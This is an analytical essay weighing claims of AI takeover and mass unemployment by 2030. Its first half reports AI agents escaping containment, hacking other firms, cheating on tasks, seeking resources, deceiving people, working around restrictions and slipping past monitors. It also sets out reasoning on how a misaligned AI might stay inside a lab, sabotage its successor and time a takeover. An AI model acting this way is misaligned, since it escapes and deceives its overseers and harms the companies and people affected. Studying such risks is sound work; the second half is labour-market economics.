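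The largest incident involved OpenAI. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave the chronology in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the first anniversary of their book. Agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The post describes groups of agents that cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, chose leaders, and looked into what would happen to them when they were shut down. Yudkowsky and his co-authors have argued for years that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so their interpretation is worth checking against the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), an interview with one of the investigators, ran under the line that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

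| Case | Intent | Ability | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on real websites | Worked around restrictions, usually to finish a task | Could act on live sites | Separate cases; Anthropic called the impact minimal |
| Claude in the UK test | Deceived a person to finish a task | Malicious code, a hacked email account | One operation |
| OpenAI's agents | Cheated on tasks and sought resources | Broke out of one company and into others | Many agents over about three months |

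In the first two cases, the agents seem to have been pursuing a task someone had given them. They treated a rule or a person as an obstacle, which suggests that training has not made models reliably respect limits when breaking them would help. None of this establishes that a model has an aim of its own that persists from one task to the next. The OpenAI agents' interest in resources and in their own survival comes closer to establishing this, but resources and survival are useful for almost any task.

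A supporter of the takeover argument can reply that an AI could take over without a persistent aim. If a company puts AI in charge of AI research, and the AI treats supervision as an obstacle to finishing the job, the company could lose control even though the AI was only trying to do what it was told. This is fair, but such an AI would have less reason to keep power once the job was done.

The risk of takeover or extinction should seem greater if researchers found a model pursuing the same unapproved aim in many unrelated tasks, even when this lowered its score. It should seem smaller if developers correctly predicted, for several generations in a row, how each new model would behave when a rule conflicts with a reward.

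### Whether training and testing would catch it

In his third lecture, Christiano warned that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. This makes good test results less informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has dangerous aims, and that a model without such aims always passes. The value of a pass then depends on how often a dangerous model would also pass:

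| Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 18% |

In the last row, passing the test hardly changes the probability that the model is dangerous. Failing it would still show that the model is dangerous, because under these assumptions only a dangerous model can fail.

OpenAI had such a failure in September 2026 and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. The case weakens the claims that tests can no longer catch anything and that companies will release whatever they build.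 It also shows that a leading company can train a more capable model that behaves worse. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI removed the cause of the problem or only the behaviour that its tests had detected.

The UK AI Security Institute found in December that AI models are getting harder to supervise. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other AIs can read it for signs of trouble. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, newer models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute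 thinks other methods can't yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

These tests measured what the models could do when instructed, so they don't show that any model would try to escape unprompted. But the results make the absence of observed plots less reassuring than it was when models had to write out their reasoning.

The best counterargument is that current models mostly behave well. Companies run thousands of agents at once, and the public record contains only a few serious incidents. But such a record can rule out only frequent misbehaviour. If 10,000 test runs produce no serious violations, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300 violations a day across a million daily tasks. The record also includes only the incidents people noticed, sometimes after a long delay. The false tip took two months to be detected and reported,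 which Philadelphia's police called "unacceptable".

Developers of superhuman AI would need methods that work on systems whose reasoning people can't fully check. Christiano told Patel that fixing flawed rewards and grading models better should help for the next few generations of AI, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed in June that the leading companies' combined plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

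Christiano and Irving could both be right. If a company used five approaches, each with a 40% chance of working, and their failures were independent, the chance that all five failed would be only 8%. If all five approaches depended on people being able to recognise good behaviour, they could fail together, and the chance that all five failed would stay close to 60%. Evidence that two methods fail for different reasons would therefore be more useful than a small improvement in either.

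### The means to act

The OpenAI incident settled an old argument by showing that AI agents can break out of one company's systems and into another's without anyone asking them to. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes these two events from full escape and from infiltration by an AI insider, which he still considered hypothetical in October. Being able to hack a company is also far short of being able to resist a government.

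Lifland thinks a misaligned AI might do better to stay inside the company that built it than to escape as soon as it could, as many people imagine it would. Most advanced chips belong to a few companies, so an escaped AI could not run many copies of itself without being noticed, and the AIs still inside those companies would soon surpass it. If it stayed, it would already have the chips. The company would give it more and more decisions because it made them better than people did, and officials would come to rely on it for the same reason. It could also shape its successor, as the AI in *AI 2027* does by sabotaging the company's research so that the next generation serves the AI's own aims. Lifland thinks an AI would have the strongest reason to escape if it expected the company to replace it with a successor it couldn't influence.

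If he is right, the number of escapes is a poor measure of the danger. A takeover from inside would look like commercial success for most of its course, which makes the theory hard to test. Outsiders could still track how many important decisions companies and governments let AI make without review, and whether staff could continue the work without it.

The risk of takeover also depends on how many different models are in use. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Kokotajlo said that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three top models, roughly ten models would make almost every decision. A flaw in one model would be present in all its copies, whereas a human conspirator has to recruit strangers who may refuse or reveal the plan.

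### Whether people could stop it

Jake Steckler, who commanded a US Army company equipped with attack helicopters and drones, made the most concrete case against a military takeover. His *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) lists three ways an AI might gain a military advantage. It could take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten leaders into ordering their forces not to fight.

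The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its weapons, and most of those weapons are not connected to the internet. Steckler was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of equipment, and says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Before an AI could control much of this equipment, the armed forces would have to replace it with systems that an AI could run, and the armed forces change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear forces used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

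This is a strong argument against a 2030 deadline, because factories, weapons and procurement take years even when planning takes minutes. But war can speed up production. Ukraine had relatively few small drones when Russia invaded in 2022 and was using more than a million a year by 2024, though mostly with human pilots.

Steckler's third route needs no new weapons. In Christiano's account, an AI resisting a government would recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If the government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI had gone rogue or a government or company was abusing it. Even helicopters that no AI can disable are of little use if their commanders don't know whom to fight or think the AI is on their side. It is hard to say how well this would work, because people have often followed untrustworthy leaders but have also united quickly against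 an obvious enemy. An AI that revealed itself too soon could become such an enemy.

Steckler also expects the world to become more alert to AI risks during the years a physical build-up would take. Institutions did react in 2026. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding the unintended actions, and OpenAI shelved a model. But OpenAI's agents had been escaping containment for about two months before they started hacking other companies, and the public didn't learn of it until the end of July.

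Such delays matter more the faster AI becomes superhuman. Christiano described AI going from moderate effects to superhuman abilities in a few months, and a two-month delay could take up most of that time. Lifland told AXRP that his median estimate for the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, with about a one-in-five chance of ten years or more. A two-month delay would take up about 8% of two years and less than 2% of ten.

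Christiano worries that "our brakes are not good enough", so he would slow down now to build better ones. Each developer fears that if it stops, someone else will continue. A public exercise in which several companies and governments shut down their most advanced models within hours, while keeping essential services running, would be good evidence that people could stop a takeover. Steckler's argument would be much weaker if armies began to depend on general-purpose models for operations that officers could no longer run themselves.

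### Whether control would last

An AI that seizes power but still needs people to run power stations and make chips hasn't secured lasting control, because those people could stop working. In *AI 2027*, robots that build more robots solve this problem. The AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027 and waits until 2030 to kill people. Lifland says the team did not feel strongly about the exact gap, but reasoned that the AI had little to lose by waiting until it was sure it could survive without people.

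Whether an AI would do better to wait before a takeover depends on how likely people are to regain control in the meantime. Suppose an AI that moved against people today would have a 90% chance of success, and another year of building robots would raise this to 99%. If *r* is the chance that people take back control during that year, waiting is better when 0.99 × (1 − *r*) is greater than 0.90, so *r* must be below about 9%. An AI that thought this risk was low would wait, and people might enjoy two prosperous years after losing control. An AI that expected people to intervene might act early with worse odds, or give up the attempt if it had something to gain from cooperating.

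Other AIs could also keep control from lasting. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland, asked why an AI should find it easy to give its successor the right aims if people find it so hard. Lifland replied that the AI would put perhaps a thousand times as much thought into the problem, and might only have to pass on aims it already had. Filan also described Guive Assadi's argument that many AIs with different aims would have to trade with one another. Each would expect stronger AIs to come later, and so have a reason to protect everyone's property, including people's, and not set a precedent for robbing the weak. Lifland doubts this because intelligence has limits, and because one group might gain a permanent advantage before such a society could form.

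Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence without any AI plotting against them. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, a state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies can use their growing wealth to change laws and opinions in their favour. This route doesn't depend on hidden aims or failed tests, so good alignment research would not be enough to block it. But it requires AI to displace people across most of society, which makes it less likely to be complete by 2030. A clear sign would be governments continuing to ignore majorities on AI policy as their income from AI grows.

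### From takeover to extinction

Wells reported that Christiano thinks a takeover would end human self-determination even if everyone survived. Christiano also considers many deaths reasonably likely, but that would still be far from extinction. If a disaster killed 99.9% of people, about eight million would survive, perhaps as many as lived on Earth when farming began. They would be spread across islands, mountains and remote settlements. No war or plague in history has come close to killing everyone.

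That difficulty protects people less once an AI has lasting control, because the survivors could not fight back and the AI could take as long as it liked. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone below 50%, though he says many of his co-authors put it close to 50% when they wrote *AI 2027*.

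His main reason is that keeping people alive would slow the AI's industrial expansion only slightly, so even a very weak concern for people might be enough to save them. He also mentions a more speculative reason, that the AI might spare people as its side of an implicit bargain with distant aliens who care about them. But an AI might decide that people were a small but avoidable threat, and Lifland imagines it killing them and then scanning their brains.

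The end-of-2030 deadline makes extinction even less likely. If an AI needs about two years to build what it needs to do without people, as in *AI 2027*, superintelligence would have to arrive by the end of 2028. An AI that arrived later could take over before the deadline and kill everyone after it. Extinction could come sooner if the AI acted before it was self-sufficient, or if people died as a side effect of something else it did.

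Lifland's argument also changes which evidence matters. Preventing a takeover may require training an AI to respect human control even when it has a great deal to gain by ignoring it, while a slight preference that people live might be enough to prevent extinction after a takeover. The good everyday behaviour of current models is weak evidence that training can produce that respect for human control. It is somewhat better evidence that training can produce the slight preference, unless models have only learned to show good behaviour to the people who grade them.

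## Testing claims of full labour replacement

Full labour replacement requires only that employers stop paying people to work. It could happen without AI developing its own aims or people losing control of it. Governments count every month how many people have jobs, so readers can check a prediction of full replacement against those counts before they consider any arguments about AI.

### How many jobs would have to disappear

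*What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the United States had 6.9 million unemployed people in November 2026, a rate of 4.0%. Dividing 6.9 million by 0.04 gives a labour force of about 172 million. If unemployment is 99% in December 2030, as Yampolskiy predicted, only 1.7 million of those people will have jobs. The table compares the job losses needed to reach that rate, and to reach the 10 to 20% that Amodei thought possible by May 2030, with the losses in the worst months on record.

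| Case | Net jobs lost per month |
|---|---|
| 99% unemployment by December 2030 | 3.3 million, for 49 months |
| 20% unemployment by May 2030 | 0.65 million, for 42 months |
| 10% unemployment by May 2030 | 0.25 million, for 42 months |
| March 2009, the worst month of the 2008–09 recession | About 0.8 million |
| April 2020, at the start of the pandemic | About 20.5 million |

For Yampolskiy's prediction of 99% unemployment to come true, the economy would have to lose jobs four times as fast as in March 2009, every month for four years. It lost jobs even faster than that in April 2020, and reaching 99% would take the equivalent of eight such months with no recovery. Most of the workers who lost jobs that April expected their employers to call them back, and about half of the jobs had returned by August.

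The path to 20% is less extreme, and its monthly pace of job losses has a precedent. Employers cut more than 0.65 million jobs a month for six months in a row, from November 2008 to April 2009, but they have never kept up that pace for the three and a half years this path requires.

Mass unemployment could also develop without mass layoffs. The Daily Upside gives a monthly hiring rate of 3.2% in spring 2026, or about five million hires. If employers hired an eighth fewer people while workers left their jobs at the usual rate, the country would lose about 650,000 jobs a month. In practice, people quit less when few companies are hiring, so hiring would have to fall further to cause the same loss. People looking for a first job would probably suffer first, and much of the research on AI and employment is about them.

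### Whether AI can do the tasks reliably

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far of AI on ordinary work. They took more than 6,600 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and turned them into about 12,000 specific assignments. Five AI models from a pool of 41 attempted each assignment. People with experience of the job then judged whether a manager would accept each result without edits.

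Across all the models, 60% of the answers were at least good enough to use, about 50% matched an average worker's, and 27% were better. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 they will succeed on 88 to 97% of the tasks, depending on how long the tasks take, and exceed an average worker's quality on 78 to 91%.

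Mertens and colleagues consider this projection an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. But their data end just before the period in which, according to METR, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before. On the older trend, the failure rate halves roughly every two and a half years, so a rate of 30% in autumn 2025 would fall to about 9% by the start of 2030. If the failure rate halves twice as often, it would fall to about 3%.

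Even a low failure rate can keep people in work. If an AI does 20 tasks a day and has an independent 5% chance of failing each one, it will complete only 36% of days without a failure. If the chance is 0.5%, it will complete 90% of them. Employers have no reason to demand perfection, since human workers also make mistakes, but somebody has to notice the AI's mistakes. If checking an answer takes a person as long as producing it would, the employer saves no labour.

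The test was also easier than a real job. Each assignment included all the information needed, and the models answered in no more than 700 words and didn't have to open files, use other software or ask a colleague. The test included only tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time, so it left out purely physical work.

When tasks took ten times as long, AI's success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower. In METR's tests on software and research tasks, the success rate falls much more steeply, so a modest improvement can take AI from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. If most office work follows the flatter pattern, AI will improve at nearly all of it at once, but gradually enough for people to see the change coming.

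### Cost, law and customers

An employer also has to connect the AI to its records, software and customers. Mertens and colleagues note that these "last-mile" costs may be substantial, especially for small firms. Suppose a task takes each bookkeeper 200 hours a year at $40 an hour, and connecting an AI that can do it costs $50,000. A firm with 100 bookkeepers spends $800,000 a year on the task and would recover the cost within a month. A firm with one bookkeeper spends $8,000 a year and would need more than six years to recover it.

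*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, gives figures on AI adoption. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, and because these firms tended to be large, they employed 32% of workers. Firms that use AI still do most of their work without it, so the paper assumes that by mid-2026 people used AI for 10% of the work in tasks where it was already helping someone. Those tasks made up about 14% of all tasks, so AI was used for roughly 1.4% of the work in the economy.

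Some laws slow adoption by reserving work for people, such as those that let only licensed professionals prescribe medicines or represent clients in court. Employers' liability for an AI's mistakes affects many more jobs. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. An employer that can't pass the blame to the AI's developer has a reason to keep an employee checking the AI's answers. Governments can change such rules quickly, and some may want to if competitors abroad gain an advantage, but displaced workers could vote against governments that do.

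Some customers will pay for a person even when a machine does the job better. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, yet people still watch humans play. Yampolskiy exempted such work from his prediction of 99% unemployment, but the exemption is hard to reconcile with that figure, which would leave 1.7 million Americans with jobs. American schools employ more than three million teachers, so the prediction would fail if parents insisted on keeping even two-thirds of them.

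### Robots and physical work

According to Korinek and colleagues, 62.4% of American workers are in "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. If AI took all of those jobs and nobody who lost one found another, unemployment would be about 64%. It could reach 99% only if machines could also care for people, build, clean, cook, drive and make repairs.

About 62 million Americans do the remaining jobs. A robot that works 120 hours a week could replace three people who work 40 hours each, so the country would need about 21 million robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted roughly 540,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, most of them unsuited to the work of a plumber or nurse. If manufacturers started from that level in 2026 and doubled their output every year, they would make about 16 million robots from 2027 to 2030. Even if the United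 States received all of them, it would be about five million short.

Production could grow faster than that. The world makes around 90 million motor vehicles a year, and a car contains far more material than a human-sized robot. American carmakers stopped making civilian cars in early 1942 and were producing weapons in huge numbers within about a year. So factory space and steel would not prevent a rapid build-up.

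Before manufacturers could mass-produce robots to replace physical labour, they would need a design that can work unsupervised in a stranger's kitchen or on a muddy building site. Superhuman AI might design such a robot in days, but engineers would still have to build and test prototypes and find enough motors, gears and batteries. If that AI arrived at the start of 2028, the world would have until the end of 2030, three years, to do all this and put the robots to work. Full replacement of office work by then is therefore much more plausible than full replacement of all work.

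### When AI does most of a job

If AI does 90% of a job, the number of positions might fall by 90%, stay the same, or grow. The outcome depends largely on how much more of the product people buy when it becomes cheaper. Economists measure this with the *price elasticity of demand*, here written ε. If ε is 1, people spend the same total amount whatever the price, so halving the price doubles the quantity they buy.

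Suppose that wages are a firm's only cost, AI is free, and AI does a share *s* of the work. Each unit then needs only 1 − *s* as much labour as before, and competition lowers the price by the same proportion. Customers buy (1 − *s*)^(−ε) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

employment compared with before = (1 − *s*)^(1 − ε)

| Share of the work AI does | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
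| 50% | 71% | 100% | 141% |
| 90% | 32% | 100% | 316% |
| 99% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Amodei's remark in May that people would expand into the remaining 10% of a job corresponds to the middle column. No real market would stay in the right-hand column for long, because customers eventually have as much of a product as they can use. The bottom row is the same for every elasticity. Automating the last 1% of a job can therefore affect employment more than automating the first 99%, so employment can't be projected directly from the trend in the share of tasks that AI can do.

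Jason Furman, who led President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, contrasts farmers with accountants, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Tractors and fertiliser made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so farm jobs largely disappeared. When spreadsheets made financial analysis cheap, businesses wanted much more of it. Furman also estimates that about ten people with AI could do much of the analysis his council did with a staff of 35. Whether two-thirds of economists would lose their jobs depends on how much more analysis governments would ask for.

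Programming is the best current test of these claims because AI already does so much of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They doubled the number of code changes they submitted, and the share that the company later reversed did not increase. But other work may become the bottleneck. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

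If releases are the better measure of useful output, a company that wants no more software than before could dismiss about 23% of its programmers, since it would need only 1/1.3, or 77%, of them. If it judged by coding activity alone, it might expect to dismiss 64%. American employers as a whole have so far made neither cut, and Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, observes that software developers' share of US employment rose over the past year.

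People who lose jobs to automation may also find new kinds of work. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate that new tasks for workers roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, but replaced about half of the tasks lost to machines from 1987 to 2017. That record is reassuring only if people, rather than AI, do the new tasks. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes AI as advancing toward mastery of all cognitive work, "including new tasks that don’t even exist yet". An AI that learns new occupations faster than people can would take the new jobs too.

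Even then, people could have paid work while computing power was scarce. A company wouldn't use chips to answer the telephone if those chips could earn $500 an hour in drug research and a person would answer it for $20 an hour. People would lose this work once an AI could do it for less than a person needs to live on. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a survey of economic models, finds that if machines could do all production, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically and workers would receive a smaller share of income. Wages could fall, or they could rise because a smaller share of a much larger economy may still be more money.

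### What employment data show so far

The best evidence that AI has already reduced employment concerns young people. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of early-career workers has fallen notably since 2022 in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. GZERO Media puts the decline at 13%. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes the study and adds that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

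Other economists doubt that AI caused the fall in junior hiring. David Deming of Harvard said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York tested that explanation by comparing younger and older workers in occupations equally exposed to AI. If AI were the cause, the two groups should have fared alike, but the younger workers did worse. One possible reason is that managers find it hard to train beginners they rarely meet.

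The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen for young workers without degrees too, although their jobs are less exposed to AI. Employ America, a research group, found that graduates' employment advantage over other workers shrank by 0.6 points between summer 2021 and ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and by another full point in the following year. The decline therefore began too early for AI to have started it, though AI may have made it worse.

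Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the most recent data, which came from the government's monthly household survey. For graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education, they compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. Most graduates enter the job market in summer, when their unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher. They also compared these graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree, to separate any effect of AI from the effect of a weak economy.

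Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump in summer 2026, and it didn't rise significantly compared with either group. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points without changing the conclusion. Unemployment tended to be higher in occupations that were easier to do remotely, which again fits Deming's explanation.

A survey of such a narrow group can miss a moderate effect. If it reached 2,500 recent graduates each summer and about 7% were unemployed, a change of less than about 1.4 percentage points between two summers could easily be chance. The study is good evidence against a collapse in graduate employment, but not against a small decline.

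Studies of the whole workforce also disagree, partly because their research questions differ. In *AI and the US labour market*, a study for the European Central Bank, Moder and Pommer (2026) grouped occupations by how easily AI could replace the workers in them. Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4% in the high-risk group, which includes graphic designers and economists, and rose by 13% in the low-risk group, which includes electricians and high school teachers. After they adjusted for trends in each industry, the gap was about 15 percentage points. They found no significant effect on wages.

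The comparison starts three years before ChatGPT and doesn't measure which employers had adopted AI. Some of the gap may come from the pandemic or from older office software. High-risk jobs made up 35% of American jobs, so their 4% decline is about two million jobs in six years, or 30,000 a month. Even if AI caused the entire decline, reaching 20% unemployment by May 2030 would take more than 20 times that pace.

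Yale's Budget Lab found no connection between measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment in its analysis of 14 October 2026, EconoTimes reports. It also found no clear change in the mix of occupations coinciding with AI's arrival. According to Lichtenberg, Peter McCrory of Anthropic found that workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude had fared no worse on unemployment than other workers. However, Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found suggestive evidence that hiring of younger workers had slowed in occupations exposed to AI.

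These results can all be true. Slower hiring can reduce employment in an occupation without raising its unemployment rate if the people who would have been hired find other work. The effect on young workers would also be too small to show up in national figures. Roughly 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs. If a third of them work in exposed occupations, a 13% decline is about half a million jobs, or 0.3% of the national total.

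The timing of all this research also limits what it can show. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that until December 2025 AI "was not actually good enough" to do the jobs that companies were cutting. If he is right, AI probably didn't cause much of the decline before then. But the lack of a large effect in data up to 2025 would then be weak evidence about what the far better models of 2026 will do.

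### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues modelled the US economy up to the start of 2030 to see what more capable AI might do. In their model, AI takes over some tasks in cognitive occupations and helps with others, so employers need fewer people for the same work. Wages in those occupations adjust gradually. Laid-off workers look for other jobs, but have more trouble finding one in an unfamiliar occupation. The results depend on assumptions about AI, and Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the three scenarios.

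| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cognitive work that AI can do | 32% | 48% | 80% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
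| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the extreme scenario, unemployment ends near the bottom of Amodei's range of 10 to 20%. In that scenario, AI can do 80% of cognitive work but people use it for only 60% of that, so employers still rely on people alone for about half of all cognitive work. Wages in other occupations end up 34% higher than they would have been without AI, because a much richer economy needs more construction and care, which AI can't yet provide.

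Unemployment in the model also depends heavily on how quickly wages fall. In the extreme scenario, if wages fall at once, unemployment among cognitive workers is only 2.6%, but their pay is more than 42% lower than it would have been without AI. If wages hardly fall, their unemployment reaches 24%. AI could therefore greatly reduce cognitive workers' pay without much effect on the unemployment rate, so anyone who predicts mass unemployment should also say what will happen to wages.

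The model can't produce full labour replacement, because it assumes that AI affects only cognitive work and leaves out rapid progress in robotics. It also leaves out the Citrini essay's feedback loop between layoffs and falling sales. Both omissions make the unemployment figures too low if events go badly. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who reviewed the work saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment and questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all, while more than one thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

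### Whether AI will spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning them into useful products, and the time people and organisations take to change how they work. Progress in AI methods can be very fast without speeding up changes in how people work. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people spending more and more of their working time directing and checking it.

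Electricity is their main precedent. At first, factories replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around a small motor for each machine, which required new buildings, new layouts and differently trained workers. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and about half around 1920.

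The usual reply is that sufficiently capable AI, unlike electricity, could do much of the work of its own adoption. It could connect itself to a company's old software, rewrite procedures, train staff and prepare documents for regulators. Companies also absorb new employees without decades of reorganisation, and they could absorb an AI in the same way if it learned a job as a person does. If established firms were still slow to adopt AI, new firms staffed almost entirely by AI could take their customers.

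Korinek and colleagues assume that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, which gives a way to compare the two views. On this curve, the ratio of work done with the new technology to work done without it doubles at regular intervals. The last row of the table starts from their estimate that people used AI for 10% of the suitable work in mid-2026, and shows how fast that share would have to grow to reach 99% by the end of 2030.

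| Case | Change in use | Time for the ratio to double |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories, 1900–1920 | 5% to 50% | 56 months |
| Modest scenario, mid-2026 to 2030 | 10% to 20% | 36 months |
| Substantial scenario | 10% to 40% | 16 months |
| Extreme scenario | 10% to 60% | 11 months |
| Nearly complete use by the end of 2030 | 10% to 99% | 5.5 months |

Nearly complete use would require AI to spread twice as fast as in the extreme scenario and ten times as fast as electric motors did. The history of electric motors doesn't rule this out, because software can spread much faster: a company can start using a new model on the day it comes out. But the "suitable work" in the table covers only work that AI can do. If AI first becomes able to do a job in 2029, its use in that job starts from near zero.

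The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is strongest for office jobs that people can do remotely, where software and reorganisation are the main obstacles. It is weaker where adoption depends on elections, court cases, building robots or a safety record that takes years to collect. More intelligence can shorten some of these delays, such as by finding a design that needs fewer tests, but it can't make a five-year trial finish in one year. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker if the AI is much better than top human experts, because all their precedents are technologies that people had to learn to use.

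The two views of how AI spreads also imply different outcomes before 2030. If AI spreads like earlier technologies, employers should keep using people for much of the work AI can do. If AI speeds up its own adoption, the delay between a new ability and its widespread use should shrink with each generation of models, and small firms should catch up with large ones as connecting AI to their systems becomes cheap.

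### What low unemployment rules out

US unemployment was 4.2% in May 2025, when Amodei gave his range. A steady rise to 10% by May 2030, the low end of that range, would have brought it to about 6% by November 2026, and a steady rise to 20%, the high end, would have brought it to about 9%. The actual rate in November 2026 was 4.0%, lower than a year earlier. Steady mass replacement of workers is not happening, and anyone who claims that it has begun has to explain why unemployment has not risen.

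The same 4.0% is much weaker evidence against losses that accelerate. Suppose the number of people whom AI has put out of work doubles every six months and reaches 16% of the labour force in May 2030, which would bring total unemployment to about 20%:

| Date | Unemployment added by AI |
|---|---|
| November 2026 | 0.1 points |
| November 2027 | 0.5 points |
| November 2028 | 2 points |
| November 2029 | 8 points |
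| May 2030 | 16 points |

The monthly unemployment rate usually has to change by about 0.2 percentage points before statisticians can rule out chance, so nobody could detect this process in the November 2026 figures. Job counts are also noisy. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and that the government removed 78,000 jobs from its earlier counts for September and October.

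Next year's unemployment rate may not be enough to test these claims either. McCrory wrote in July that he didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year, and Carbonaro lists forecasts of 4.1% to 4.5% for 2027. In the accelerating case, AI would have added only half a percentage point to the unemployment rate by November 2027, which economists could easily attribute to something else. Almost all the difference between Korinek and colleagues' modest and extreme scenarios also appears after 2027.

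Low unemployment affects the two kinds of claim differently, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, before looking at any data, someone gives a 20% chance to steady replacement that has already begun, 20% to a sudden change around 2029, and 60% to neither. They put the chance of seeing 4.0% unemployment in 2026 at 5% if steady replacement has begun, 90% if a sudden change is coming, and 95% if neither is true. Once they see that figure, the chance of steady replacement falls to about 1%, while the chance of a sudden change rises slightly, to about 24%. Low unemployment can't make a sudden change much less likely, because people who expect one also expected unemployment to be low in 2026.

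Low unemployment will become stronger evidence against these claims as the deadlines approach, because the same job losses would have to happen in less time. If unemployment is still about 4% at the end of 2028, reaching 20% by May 2030 would require a net loss of about 1.6 million jobs a month for 17 months. That monthly loss is twice the loss in the worst month of 2009. Reaching 99% by December 2030 would require a net loss of 6.8 million jobs a month for two years.

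## Weighing the opinions of experts, insiders and markets

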